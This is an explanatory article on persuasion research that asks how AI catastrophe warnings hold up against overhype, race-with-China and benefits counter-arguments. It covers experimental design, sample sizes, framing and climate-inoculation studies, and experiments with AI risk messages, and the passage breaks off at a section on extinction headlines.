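# AI Catastrophe Warnings Against Skeptical and Race Arguments: What Happens When the Public Hears Both

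## The messages, and what it means for one to win

Catastrophe warnings are messages that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, escape human control or cause some other large-scale disaster. Researchers, company heads and campaign groups issue them, often to argue for regulating or slowing AI. Three counter-messages from their opponents recur in American politics. The overhype argument is that AI is much less capable or less dangerous than those issuing the warnings claim. The race argument is that regulating or slowing AI would give China the lead. The benefits argument is that AI's gains outweigh its risks.

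Researchers can test whether one of these messages persuades by showing it to people by itself and then asking for their opinion. Outside an experiment, people rarely see only one side. A warning that moves opinion by itself may or may not do so under two-sided exposure, when people see the opposed messages together or one after the other. Testing that takes a more demanding experiment.

### The warning and three replies

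On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. By Thursday 10 September, Coxon's post had over 150 million views, according to the Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026), who complained that he never explained what anyone should do about the danger. This matters for measuring a warning's effect, because if the warning names no remedy, people who go from "this could kill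 us" to "so regulate it" have taken the second step by themselves.

Two days after the post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) made the overhype argument in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He told readers not to worry about Coxon's scenario and said a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" was making the situation worse. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the technical part of the argument. Speaking in Paris on 16 September, he described large language models as very limited and no viable path to humanlike intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reported. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) gives his view of the danger in its headline. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan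 on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that talk of it does harm once it dominates public discussion.

Some critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that favour dominant firms. Coxon had tried to preempt this accusation by writing that his warning was not a marketing stunt. The accusation about motive is logically separate from any claim about what AI can do, and an experimenter who puts both in one text will not know which one persuaded readers.

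People who make the race argument can accept the danger and still reject the remedy. David Sacks, previously President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, made the race argument in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model that beat American systems on several benchmarks. Some in Washington were then pushing for federal agencies to approve AI models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. A month earlier, he had put the American lead at only six to nine months, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). Speakers mix these messages freely, and Sacks also used part of the overhype argument when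 he blamed "hysteria" and companies seeking rules to suit themselves.

Of the three arguments, the benefits argument is the hardest to find on its own. Trump came close on 19 November 2026, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", then opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had made a related argument at a summit in Paris in 2025, warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

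Marcus and LeCun deny that the catastrophe is coming, so a reader they persuade should worry less. A reader persuaded by Sacks's race argument may worry as much as before and still oppose a licensing regime. A study that asks only how worried people are could therefore miss most of the race argument's effect. Asking only about regulation could lead a study to misread the overhype argument, because Marcus insists that AI is already causing real harm, and a reader he persuades could stop fearing extinction but still want rules.

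### How common the race frame was, and who uses it now

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes one consideration stand out. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, provides a count for the race with China, though an old one. The team searched 7.9 million articles that 325 US news sources published between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They recorded a "Competition" frame wherever a term such as "arms race", "rivalry", "battle" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and ran similar searches for three other frames.

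| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (AI as a race) | 1,702 | 728 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 |

The race frame was the most common of the four, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. Even so, only 1.3% of that year's AI articles used it, and more than 95% of all the AI articles used none of the four frames. The race frame's share peaked in 2015 and later levelled off.

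The count also includes many uses that have nothing to do with China. The frame covers competition between companies, and Google is the organization these articles name most. PR Newswire, a press release service, accounts for 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than a fifth. The closest frame in the table to a catastrophe warning is Killer Robots, whose search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but it mainly captures debate about autonomous weapons. The database was missing The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, and the series ends two years before ChatGPT. The series is good evidence that Americans could encounter race language well before they heard most of today's warnings, but it is not evidence about the current balance of messages.

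For the years since, there are accounts of who uses the race argument but no comparable count. The fullest is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history. Its author discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk. That is a reason for some caution, but the examples are concrete. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements on the same theme in 2025. Rival political groups have since begun to spend on AI in elections,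 and one of the largest, Leading the Future, lists preventing Chinese superiority in AI among its goals.

Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this idea is false, partly because a lead in AI lasts only months before rivals catch up. Others use race language to argue for more government control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, and he argues for tighter chip export controls on that basis. Race language is therefore a counter-message only when someone uses it against a warning or regulation.

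Trump has long said that regulation would help China lead, but on 20 November 2026 he announced that he and President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. Sacks's argument assumes that only one side accepts limits, so it would not apply to limits that bind both countries.

### Four groups

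Comparing people who saw Coxon's post with people who did not would reveal little about whether a warning like Coxon's still persuades people after they hear a reply like Sacks's. The people who saw the post probably follow AI news more closely, and they may have been more worried (or more dismissive) to begin with.

Randomization deals with this. A computer assigns each participant to a group by chance, so the groups are similar on average in age, party, earlier opinion and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups' average answers then comes from the messages and from chance, and statisticians can calculate how much chance is likely to contribute.

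To study two opposed messages the researcher needs four groups. The first sees neither message, perhaps an unrelated text of the same length. The second sees only the warning, the third only the counter-message, and the fourth sees both, ideally with half its members reading them in the reverse order. Everyone then answers the same question, for instance how strongly they support regulating AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Three subtractions matter:

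- The one-sided effect of the warning is the average of the warning-only group minus the average of the group that saw neither. The counter-message has a one-sided effect too, calculated in the same way.
- The net effect is the average of the group that saw both minus the average of the group that saw neither.
- The effect of the warning on people who also saw the counter-message is the average of the group that saw both minus the average of the counter-message-only group.

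The second number, the net effect, shows whether the whole argument left the public more supportive of regulation. The third is more useful to a campaigner whose opponents will speak whatever she does, because she is choosing between a public that hears only them and one that hears both sides. A study can measure it only if it includes a group that hears the counter-message alone.

### What "cancels" can mean

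Suppose the group that saw neither message averages 50, the warning-only group 56 and the counter-message-only group 47. The warning's one-sided effect is then +6 and the counter-message's is −3. If the two effects simply add, the group that saw both should average 50 + 6 − 3 = 53.

| Average after both messages | Net effect | Effect of the warning on people who also saw the counter-message | Departure from simple addition |
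|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | +3 | +6 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| 47 | −3 | 0 | −6 |

If support for regulation ends up at 53, neither message has interfered with the other. The warning has the same effect as it did alone, and the public is 3 points more favourable to regulation because the warning was the stronger message.

If the audience's average is 50, a newspaper could fairly report that the messages cancelled out, since people who heard both sides hold the same average view as people who heard neither. But the warning still had an effect, because without it the average would have been 47.

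A result of 47 means the counter-message wins outright, because people who saw both messages answer just like people who saw only the counter-message. A result of 56 means the warning wins outright, because adding the counter-message doesn't change the answers of people who saw the warning.

"Cancels" can therefore mean that the net effect is zero or that the warning adds nothing once the counter-message is present, and one can be true without the other. If the counter-message in the example were instead as strong as the warning, it alone would lower support from 50 to 44. Simple addition would then predict 50 + 6 − 6 = 50 for people who hear both. The net effect would be zero, but the warning would still raise support by its full 6 points, from 44 to 50, because neither message weakened the other. So it helps to know each message's frame strength (how persuasive people judge it when they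 rate it separately) before interpreting a net effect of zero.

The 47 in the last column can be read in two ways. The counter-message may have wiped out the warning's 6-point effect, or the warning may have made the counter-message three times as effective, since the counter-message lowers the result by 9 points after the warning (from 56 to 47) but by only 3 on its own. Both readings fit the same numbers, so only further measurements or a theory of what happens in the reader's mind could show which is right.

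### Why the test is expensive

Answers on a 0-to-100 scale scatter widely. Assume a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average, of 25 points. Assume also that the researcher wants 80% power: if the effect is real and as large as she supposes, four out of five such studies should detect it at the usual 5% significance level. For a 6-point one-sided effect, the number of people she needs in each group is

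2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 6² ≈ 270.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 2 is there because she is subtracting one uncertain average from another.

To detect a departure from simple addition she has to combine all four averages (both, minus warning only, minus counter-message only, plus neither), so the 2 becomes a 4. The departure in the middle row of the table is also only 3 points, half the size of the one-sided effect, and halving an effect quadruples the sample:

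4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 3² ≈ 2,200.

That is eight times as many people per group and close to 9,000 in all. Testing one warning against each of the three counter-messages would take eight groups and more than 17,000 people.

The four-group design with 270 people per group has about a one-in-six chance of detecting that 3-point departure. If the effects simply add and the net effect is plus 3, as in the top row, about seven in ten studies of that size would still find no significant net effect. Researchers could easily conclude that hearing both sides cancelled the warning, when their sample was too small to detect the effect.

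The study needs fewer participants if they answer the regulation question both before and after the messages, because the researcher can then remove much of the variation in their initial views. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers, the required sample falls from 2,200 to about 800. However, people who have just given an answer may stick to it, which would make every message look weaker than it is.

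## What earlier research on competing political messages found

In a typical framing experiment of the 1990s, each participant saw one framing of a policy question, and answers varied greatly with the framing. Some political scientists concluded that whoever chose the frame could largely determine public opinion. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that voters in real disputes hear both sides, and in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004) they tested how people respond to competing frames.

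### Opposed frames and prior values

Sniderman and Theriault ran their experiments within opinion surveys. In one, interviewers asked whether a hate group should have the right to hold a political rally. Support was 85% when the question opened with the importance of free speech and 45% when it opened with the risk of violence. Other respondents heard both considerations. A second experiment, on government spending, contrasted the aim of helping poor people get ahead with the prospect of higher taxes.

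People who heard both frames gave answers that matched their general political values more closely than people who heard only one. A single frame could pull a conservative towards a liberal answer, or a liberal towards a conservative one. When people heard both, most took the side their values favoured.

This result is easy to confuse with a net effect of zero. In the earlier example, people who see no message about AI average 50 on a 0-to-100 scale of support for regulation. Suppose the half who generally favour regulating business average 55 and the other half 45. After hearing both sides, the two halves might move to 60 and 40. The overall average is still 50, so the net effect is zero, but the gap between the halves has grown from 10 points to 20. Researchers can see this only if they ask about values before showing the messages.

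It is also less clear which values people would return to on AI. Tax and welfare have divided left from right for generations, so most people asked about them have a side to return to. Someone who distrusts both the federal government and the technology companies has no such guide for judging a licensing scheme for AI models.

Both frames in the rally experiment were also familiar and persuasive, since people already understand the value of free speech and the danger of a riot. Sniderman and Theriault therefore showed what happens when people hear two good arguments, but not what happens when one is much better than the other.

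### Strong frames and weak ones

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the effects of competing messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They ran experiments with adults and college students on two issues, a plan to limit urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They varied which side's arguments, or frames, participants heard, how often they heard them and how strong the frames were. On urban growth, the strong frame in favour was that the plan would preserve open space, and the strong frame against was its economic cost. The weak frame in favour was that the plan would build a sense of community, and the weak frame against was that voters lacked the competence to decide the issue.

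Participants who read a strong frame alone shifted their opinions toward it. When they read two opposing strong frames, the effects roughly cancelled out, as Sniderman and Theriault would have expected. When they read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved toward the strong frame, and repeating the weak frame did little to change this. In some cases the weak frame backfired, and people who read it alongside a strong opposing frame ended up further from its position than if they had not read it. Chong and Druckman concluded that framing effects depend more on the quality of frames than on how often people hear them, and that competition changes the influence of framing without removing it.

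In their explanation, for a frame to affect a reader's opinion, she must already understand the consideration it raises, the consideration must come to mind, and she must judge it relevant and convincing. Someone who sees a single frame may skip that last step and answer with whatever is on her mind. Seeing conflicting frames pushes her to compare them, and a poor argument then fails to persuade her.

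If the same holds for AI, how often people hear that regulation helps China matters less than how strong they find the argument. An advertising campaign that repeats a weak argument would be a poor use of money, at least once people are also hearing a strong reply. But Chong and Druckman's participants read only a few short passages, and reading an argument twice in an experiment is very different from hearing it two hundred times over an election season.

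### How researchers measure strength, and whether the theory is circular

In a pretest, Chong and Druckman asked a separate group of people to rate the effectiveness of a set of arguments on each issue. They used the highly rated arguments as strong frames in the main experiment and the low-rated ones as weak frames.

Critics object that if a strong frame is one that people find persuasive, the claim that strong frames persuade is nearly true by definition. The pretest also doesn't explain why people find open space a better reason than community. The only guidance it gives a campaigner who wants to write a strong frame is to write several and test them.

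The complaint is weaker against the claim about competition. People in the pretest rate each argument without an opposing one, and different people then read the arguments in opposed pairs. The definition doesn't guarantee that the higher-rated message will win. The two messages' effects could add together, each message could lose half its effect, or whichever came last could win. The ratings can therefore be used to predict the result of two-sided exposure, and an experiment can prove that prediction wrong.

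A more serious difficulty is that ratings may change over time. An argument that people rate as weak in June can become strong by September if an event or a famous speaker makes it believable. Ratings also depend on what else the rater has just read, as one of the climate experiments below shows. News about AI changes from week to week, so a pretest of AI arguments is useful only if the researcher runs it shortly before the main experiment and with the same kind of people.

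### Weeks between messages

People rarely hear the two sides at the same time. Marcus answered Coxon within two days, but many people who saw the warning will have heard an opposing message weeks later or not at all.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman reported two experiments in which some participants read opposing messages in one sitting and others read them days or weeks apart. Messages read together canceled each other out, but when time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

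The exceptions were people who evaluate information as it arrives. In one experiment, on the Patriot Act, the researchers instructed some participants to judge each argument as they read it. In the other, they identified such people with a personality measure of how strongly people tend to form evaluations. These participants formed an opinion after the first message, kept it, and gave the later message less weight.

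The consequences can be large. In the earlier example, the warning alone raises support for regulation by 6 points and the counter-message alone lowers it by 3. Suppose each effect halves every week and the combined effect is their sum.

| Sequence | Warning's remaining effect | Counter-message's remaining effect | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the same day | +6 | −3 | +3 |
| Warning, then counter-message two weeks later | +1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
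| Counter-message, then warning two weeks later | +6 | −0.75 | +5.25 |

The same two texts leave the public more or less favourable to regulation depending on when people see them. A researcher who shows both messages in one session measures the effect in the first row, which is the right number for someone who reads a news article quoting both sides. The second row is closer for a voter who sees a warning in September and an attack advertisement in late October.

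By contrast, an older finding is that a message can persuade people more some time after they receive it than it did immediately, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. It can happen when people have a reason to discount the message, such as a source they don't trust, and that reason loses its force over time. Kumkale and Albarracín's (2004) meta-analysis found that the increase in persuasion was larger when the arguments and the reason for discounting them both had a strong initial impact, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for discounting came after the message.

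The accusation that AI companies exaggerate danger for commercial reasons fits this description well, because it attacks the source and critics usually make it after a warning has appeared. A survey taken the same day could then find that the accusation had eliminated the warning's effect, while a survey a month later found that part of the effect had returned. There is no reason to expect such a recovery after the overhype argument itself, because it is about the warning's content rather than its source.

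### The climate parallel

Warnings about climate change are the closest precedent for AI warnings. Scientists warned of a large future danger and asked for regulation, and organized opponents replied that the danger was exaggerated or unproven. The most informative experiment is in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017).

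The researchers chose the counter-message with a pretest. A nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked six common statements by climate sceptics for familiarity and persuasiveness, and the claim that scientists do not agree ranked highest on both. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore used the text of a real petition, purportedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists, which denies that carbon dioxide will cause catastrophic heating. They removed details about who had organized it. The opposing message was a pie chart stating that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening.

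The researchers recruited 2,167 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to six groups. Participants estimated the percentage of scientists who agree, both before and after reading. Four of the groups followed the four-group design, and the people who saw neither message did a word puzzle instead. The other two groups read the consensus message, then a warning about misleading claims, and then the petition.

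| Group | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 72.2 | 72.5 | +0.4 |
| Consensus message only | 70.6 | 90.3 | +19.7 |
| Petition only | 72.0 | 63.1 | −9.0 |
| Consensus message, then petition | 73.5 | 73.0 | −0.5 |
| Consensus message, short advance warning, then petition | 73.3 | 79.8 | +6.5 |
| Consensus message, detailed advance warning, then petition | 71.2 | 83.9 | +12.7 |

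On net, the petition cancelled the consensus message. People who saw both changed their estimates by about 1 point less than people who saw neither, a difference well within chance. If the effects of the two messages had simply added together, their estimates would have risen by about 10 points. The actual change fell 10.9 points short of that, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points based on the standard errors that van der Linden and colleagues published. That gap is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

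Even so, people who saw both messages ended about 8.5 points above people who saw only the petition, a little under half of the 19.4-point effect the consensus message had without opposition.

The order of the messages makes both results harder to interpret. The petition always came straight after the pie chart, and no group saw them in the reverse order. If the last message has an advantage, some of the cancellation was due to the petition's position and would shrink or reverse if the pie chart came last.

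The ratings fit poorly with the idea that the stronger frame wins. At the end of the survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how convincing they found what they had read. Those who saw only the consensus message gave it 5.11, and those who saw only the petition gave it 3.71. The consensus message also had the larger effect when shown alone, yet the two messages cancelled out when participants saw both. Participants who saw both rated each message lower, giving the consensus message 4.80 and the petition 3.26. People evidently find an argument less convincing during a dispute than their ratings of it in isolation suggest.

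### How far the climate results carry over

Estimates of scientific agreement are unusually easy to change. The pie chart contains the number that the question asks for, so a participant can give a high estimate by remembering it. The messages had no notable effect on other beliefs, such as whether humans are causing climate change or how worrying it is, except that the consensus message on its own raised support for public action by 0.14 points. So even without an opposing message, the 19-point gain in perceived scientific agreement mostly did not carry over to people's own views.

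Warnings about AI also can't cite a consensus like the 97% among climate scientists, because experts such as Hubinger and LeCun disagree about the danger itself. An honest message about expert opinion on AI would have to describe that disagreement, which makes a weaker opening than the pie chart. Pointing to fake signatures could rebut the false claim that climate experts disagree, but it can't rebut the same claim about AI, which is true.

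*Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames in the Face of a Climate Change Denial Counter-Frame* (2016), by Aaron McCright and colleagues, tested four reasons for acting on climate change: economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship and public health. Some participants also read a message denying climate change. The four reasons had little or no effect on people's beliefs about climate change. The denial message lowered belief that climate change is real, trust in climate science, awareness of the consequences and support for cutting emissions soon.

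In that experiment, the counter-message prevailed because the frames in favour of action had very little effect to begin with. Which of the two climate experiments resembles AI more closely depends on how much a catastrophe warning on its own changes people's views on policy.

The climate experiments also differ on who responds to counter-messages. McCright and colleagues found that denial affected conservatives more than moderates or liberals. Cook's (2019) review of the field likewise reports that climate misinformation disproportionately influences conservatives and has little or no effect on liberals. But the petition by itself lowered estimates by almost the same amount among Democrats (9.1 points), independents (8.5) and Republicans (9.0).

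Party made a difference only when people saw both messages. Democrats and independents returned roughly to where they had started, while Republicans ended 8 points lower, about where the petition alone left them. Yet the consensus message alone moved Republicans by 23 points, more than anyone else. This looks like the return to prior values that Sniderman and Theriault described. The evidence is thin, since the 390 Republicans were split across six groups of about 65 each, and a gap of 8 or 9 points between parties is only about twice its standard error.

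Averages can also hide differences between open-minded and closed-minded readers. Erik Nisbet and colleagues (2013) tested for such differences in a study of competing climate frames. Neither trait coincides with party, so an AI study that divides its sample only into Democrats and Republicans may miss the division that matters.

### Warning people in advance

The last two rows of the climate table concern inoculation. The term comes from an analogy with vaccines that the psychologist William McGuire developed around 1960. People are first warned that someone will try to mislead them, then shown a weakened version of the misleading argument along with its refutation, so they have an answer ready when they meet the full argument later.

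In the short version, participants read that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to suggest that scientists disagree, followed by a reminder that almost all climate scientists agree. The detailed version added that the petition's signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% had a background in climate science. The short version preserved about a third of the consensus message's effect and the detailed version about two-thirds.

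With the detailed version of the advance warning, the final change of 12.7 points was slightly more than the sum of the two messages' separate effects. The warning reduced the petition's influence to roughly what it was when people read the petition alone, but did not make them immune to it.

Part of the gain may come from repetition rather than inoculation. Both advance warnings repeated that scientists agree, so participants in those groups heard the consensus message twice. No group heard it twice without the warning about misleading tactics, and no group received the warning without the pie chart. The researchers also could not measure how quickly the protection fades, because each participant answered in a single session. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2020) later followed a much smaller sample for a week and reported that the protection lasted that long.

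Inoculation discredits an argument in advance, which is harder when the argument is reasonable. A campaigner can warn people that someone will cite a fake petition, but it is harder to forewarn them about Sacks's claim that other countries would ignore American rules, because that is a prediction and she would have to argue against it on the merits. She can more easily forewarn people that critics will call the warnings marketing, as Coxon did. Critics can also inoculate the public against the next warning by telling people to expect self-interested scare stories from AI companies, much as van der Linden's team forewarned people about the petition.

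### Objections that a speaker raises herself

A persuader can also bring up the other side's case in her own message. Researchers call this a two-sided message. It differs from two-sided exposure because one speaker chooses which objection to mention, how well to put it and whether to answer it.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, the standard source on one-sided and two-sided messages, covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a popular summary. On topics other than consumer advertising, messages that named an objection and rebutted it were more credible and more persuasive than messages that left it out. Messages that named an objection without rebutting it were less persuasive than messages that left it out, and no more credible. An earlier meta-analysis had ranked the three kinds of message in the same order.

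A warning about AI that says "some people worry this would help China" and moves on should therefore do worse than one that never mentions China. A warning that also gives a good reason why limits would not give China the lead should do better than either. Coxon's post could not easily have included such a rebuttal, because it proposed no remedy to defend.

These average differences are small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, including whether a message is one-sided or two-sided. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but the choice of form made little difference to persuasion, and the form that was better on average did not reliably win in a particular case. Following the rule about rebuttal therefore gives a campaigner only a slight advantage.

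The case for raising objections to your own claim is stronger when an opponent will speak afterwards. In a 1953 study by Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis, students heard a recorded talk arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One version gave only supporting arguments, while the other also raised the main objections before reaching the same conclusion. Some of the students later heard a second speaker argue the opposite. Among those who heard no reply, the net shift towards the claim was 64% for the one-sided version and 69% for the other. Among those who heard the reply, it was 2% for the one-sided version and 61% for the other. Testing a message without a reply may therefore not show how well it will hold up against one.

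### Rival predictions for AI

Psychologists have long found that bad news affects people more than good news of the same size. Michael Cobb and James Kuklinski (1997) tested political arguments for and against the North American Free Trade Agreement and health care reform, and found that the arguments against were generally more persuasive.

The advantage of negative messages leads to two conflicting predictions for AI. If a negative message is one that describes a disaster, the catastrophe warning has the advantage over the overhype and benefits arguments, which are reassuring. Neither the warning nor the race argument has an advantage over the other, because both describe disasters. If a negative message is one that attacks a proposal, as in Cobb and Kuklinski's experiments, all the counter-messages have the advantage once the question is about a specific law rather than fear of AI.

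The table uses the same invented averages as before: 50 with neither message, 56 with the warning alone, 47 with the counter-message alone, and 53 with both if the effects simply add.

| Prediction | Average after both messages | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | About 50 in either order, with answers closer to people's prior values | A net effect clearly above or below zero |
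| The stronger frame wins | Near 56 if people rated the warning higher in a pretest, near 47 if they rated the counter-message higher | The lower-rated message moves opinion as far as it does alone |
| The last message wins | Near 56 if the warning comes last, near 47 if the counter-message does, and more so with weeks in between | The same average in both orders, even weeks apart |
| Negative messages win (a disaster is the negative message) | Near 56 against the overhype and benefits arguments; no prediction against the race argument | Reassurance pulls the average most of the way back to 50 or below |
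| Negative messages win (opposition to a proposal is the negative message) | Near 47 when the question is about a specific law | The warning keeps its full effect on support for the law |

Several of these can be true at once, which makes a single result hard to interpret. If an experiment always puts the counter-message second and the average answer to a question about a specific law is 47, the stronger frame, the last message and the second version of the negative prediction would all explain that result equally well. To separate them, a researcher would have to reverse the order for half the participants, rate the messages beforehand, and ask about fear of AI as well as about the law.

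## What AI warnings and counter-messages do on their own

How much a counter-message can reduce a catastrophe warning's effect depends on how large that effect is on its own. The most useful evidence on AI comes from experiments in which some people read a message about AI's risks, others read one about its benefits, and a control group read neither. Two of these experiments also measured views on regulation.

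### Two articles about life with AI

The larger of the two studies appeared in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group then answered the questions without reading an article, while a second group first read a mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All" and a third read one on AI's risks. Both articles were a little over 400 words long and covered the same subjects. On education, for example, the benefits article promised lessons tailored to each student, and the risks article warned that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers.

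On seven-point scales, the benefits article raised the belief that AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points, and the risks article lowered it by 0.80. On whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the benefits article moved answers up by 0.24 and the risks article down by 0.67. The researchers also report 0.24 and 0.67 for support for developing AI further, which may be a copying error.

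Readers of the risks article scored 0.21 higher than the control group on how important they thought it was for the federal government to regulate AI. The benefits article had no significant effect on this measure, although the researchers had predicted that it would lower support for regulation. The risks article also reduced trust in science by 0.22 and raised agreement by 0.31 with the view that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications. The benefits article did not change either of these.

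The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This weakens the comparison with the control group, which had no article to read. The rule may partly explain why the control group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 for the benefits article and 877 for the risks article. The comparison between the two article groups is safer because the rule removed hasty readers from both.

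The length of a message seems to matter too. When *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested single sentences instead of articles, support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the frightening one.

### Two messages about energy

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. The positive message was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative message was that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Some participants were told the information came from a scientist and others that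 it came from a news report, but the source made almost no difference.

The answer scales ran from −100 to +100. The control group averaged 8.5 on whether AI will be good for the environment. The positive message raised that average by 20.5 points, and the negative message lowered it by 29.4.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 41.7 in the control group. The negative message raised it by 5.4 points and the positive message lowered it by 4.2. Brodeur and his co-authors present both effects as findings in their abstract, but the p-values, 0.027 and 0.069, come from one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. In two-sided tests they would be about 0.054 and 0.138, and neither effect would pass the usual 5% threshold.

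The table converts the main results of both experiments to the 0-to-100 scale used earlier. "n.s." marks an effect that was not significant even by the researchers' own tests.

| Question | Experiment | Benefits message | Risk message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | Articles | +6.7 | −13.3 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | Articles | +4.0 | −11.2 |
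| AI will be good for the environment | Energy | +10.3 | −14.7 |
| AI will be good for humanity | Energy | +0.9 (n.s.) | −5.3 |
| I will use chatbots more | Energy | −0.3 (n.s.) | −4.7 |
| Government should subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling | Energy | +7.7 | −3.1 |
| Regulating AI is important | Articles | n.s. | +3.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | Energy | −2.1 (n.s.) | +2.7 |

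### Which side moves people more

The risk message changed beliefs about AI more than the positive message did in both experiments. The difference was largest for the articles, with the risks article moving answers two to three times as far as the benefits article. The negative energy message also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, which it did not mention, while the positive message had no such side effect.

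Older research on bad news would predict this, but the texts also differed in other ways. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their positive message was about buildings, while their negative one was about AI in general, so it is unsurprising that the negative one spread further. The two articles were better matched. Even so, we cannot tell from one pair of texts whether bad news is more powerful or these researchers happened to write a better article about risks. Pretesting the strength of each article's framing would have helped.

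On regulation, the advantage of the risk message is much less clear. In the energy experiment, the two effects were 2.7 and 2.1 points in opposite directions, and the difference in their size is far smaller than the margin of error. In the article experiment, only the risk message had a significant effect, but this does not establish that it was stronger, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be similar in size.

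The benefits messages may have had so little effect on support for regulation because neither argued against it. A reader can believe that AI will improve medical diagnosis and still want the government to supervise it. In politics, people who make the benefits argument usually add that rules would delay or prevent the gains, but neither experiment included that claim. Support for stricter environmental rules was also already high before anyone read a message, at about 71 on the 0-to-100 scale.

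The benefits message, which praised AI for saving energy in buildings, did better on the question about subsidizing AI for that purpose. It also increased people's preference for an AI-enabled thermostat over a traditional one, while the negative message had no significant effect on that choice. Each message moved opinion most on questions close to its own subject. A catastrophe warning might therefore increase support for a law on dangerous AI systems more than an article about schools and surveillance increases support for regulation in general.

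These effects also mean that a test of competition needs more people. The earlier example assumed that a warning raises support for regulation by 6 points, but the risk messages raised it by about 3. The spread of answers in the energy experiment was about 24 points, close to the 25 assumed before. Detecting a 3-point effect takes about 1,100 people in each group, and detecting whether competition halves that effect takes about 8,700 in each of the four groups.

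### Headlines about extinction

The articles were about errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, and the energy message was about electricity use, so neither risk message was a catastrophe warning. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested headlines about human extinction and loss of control.

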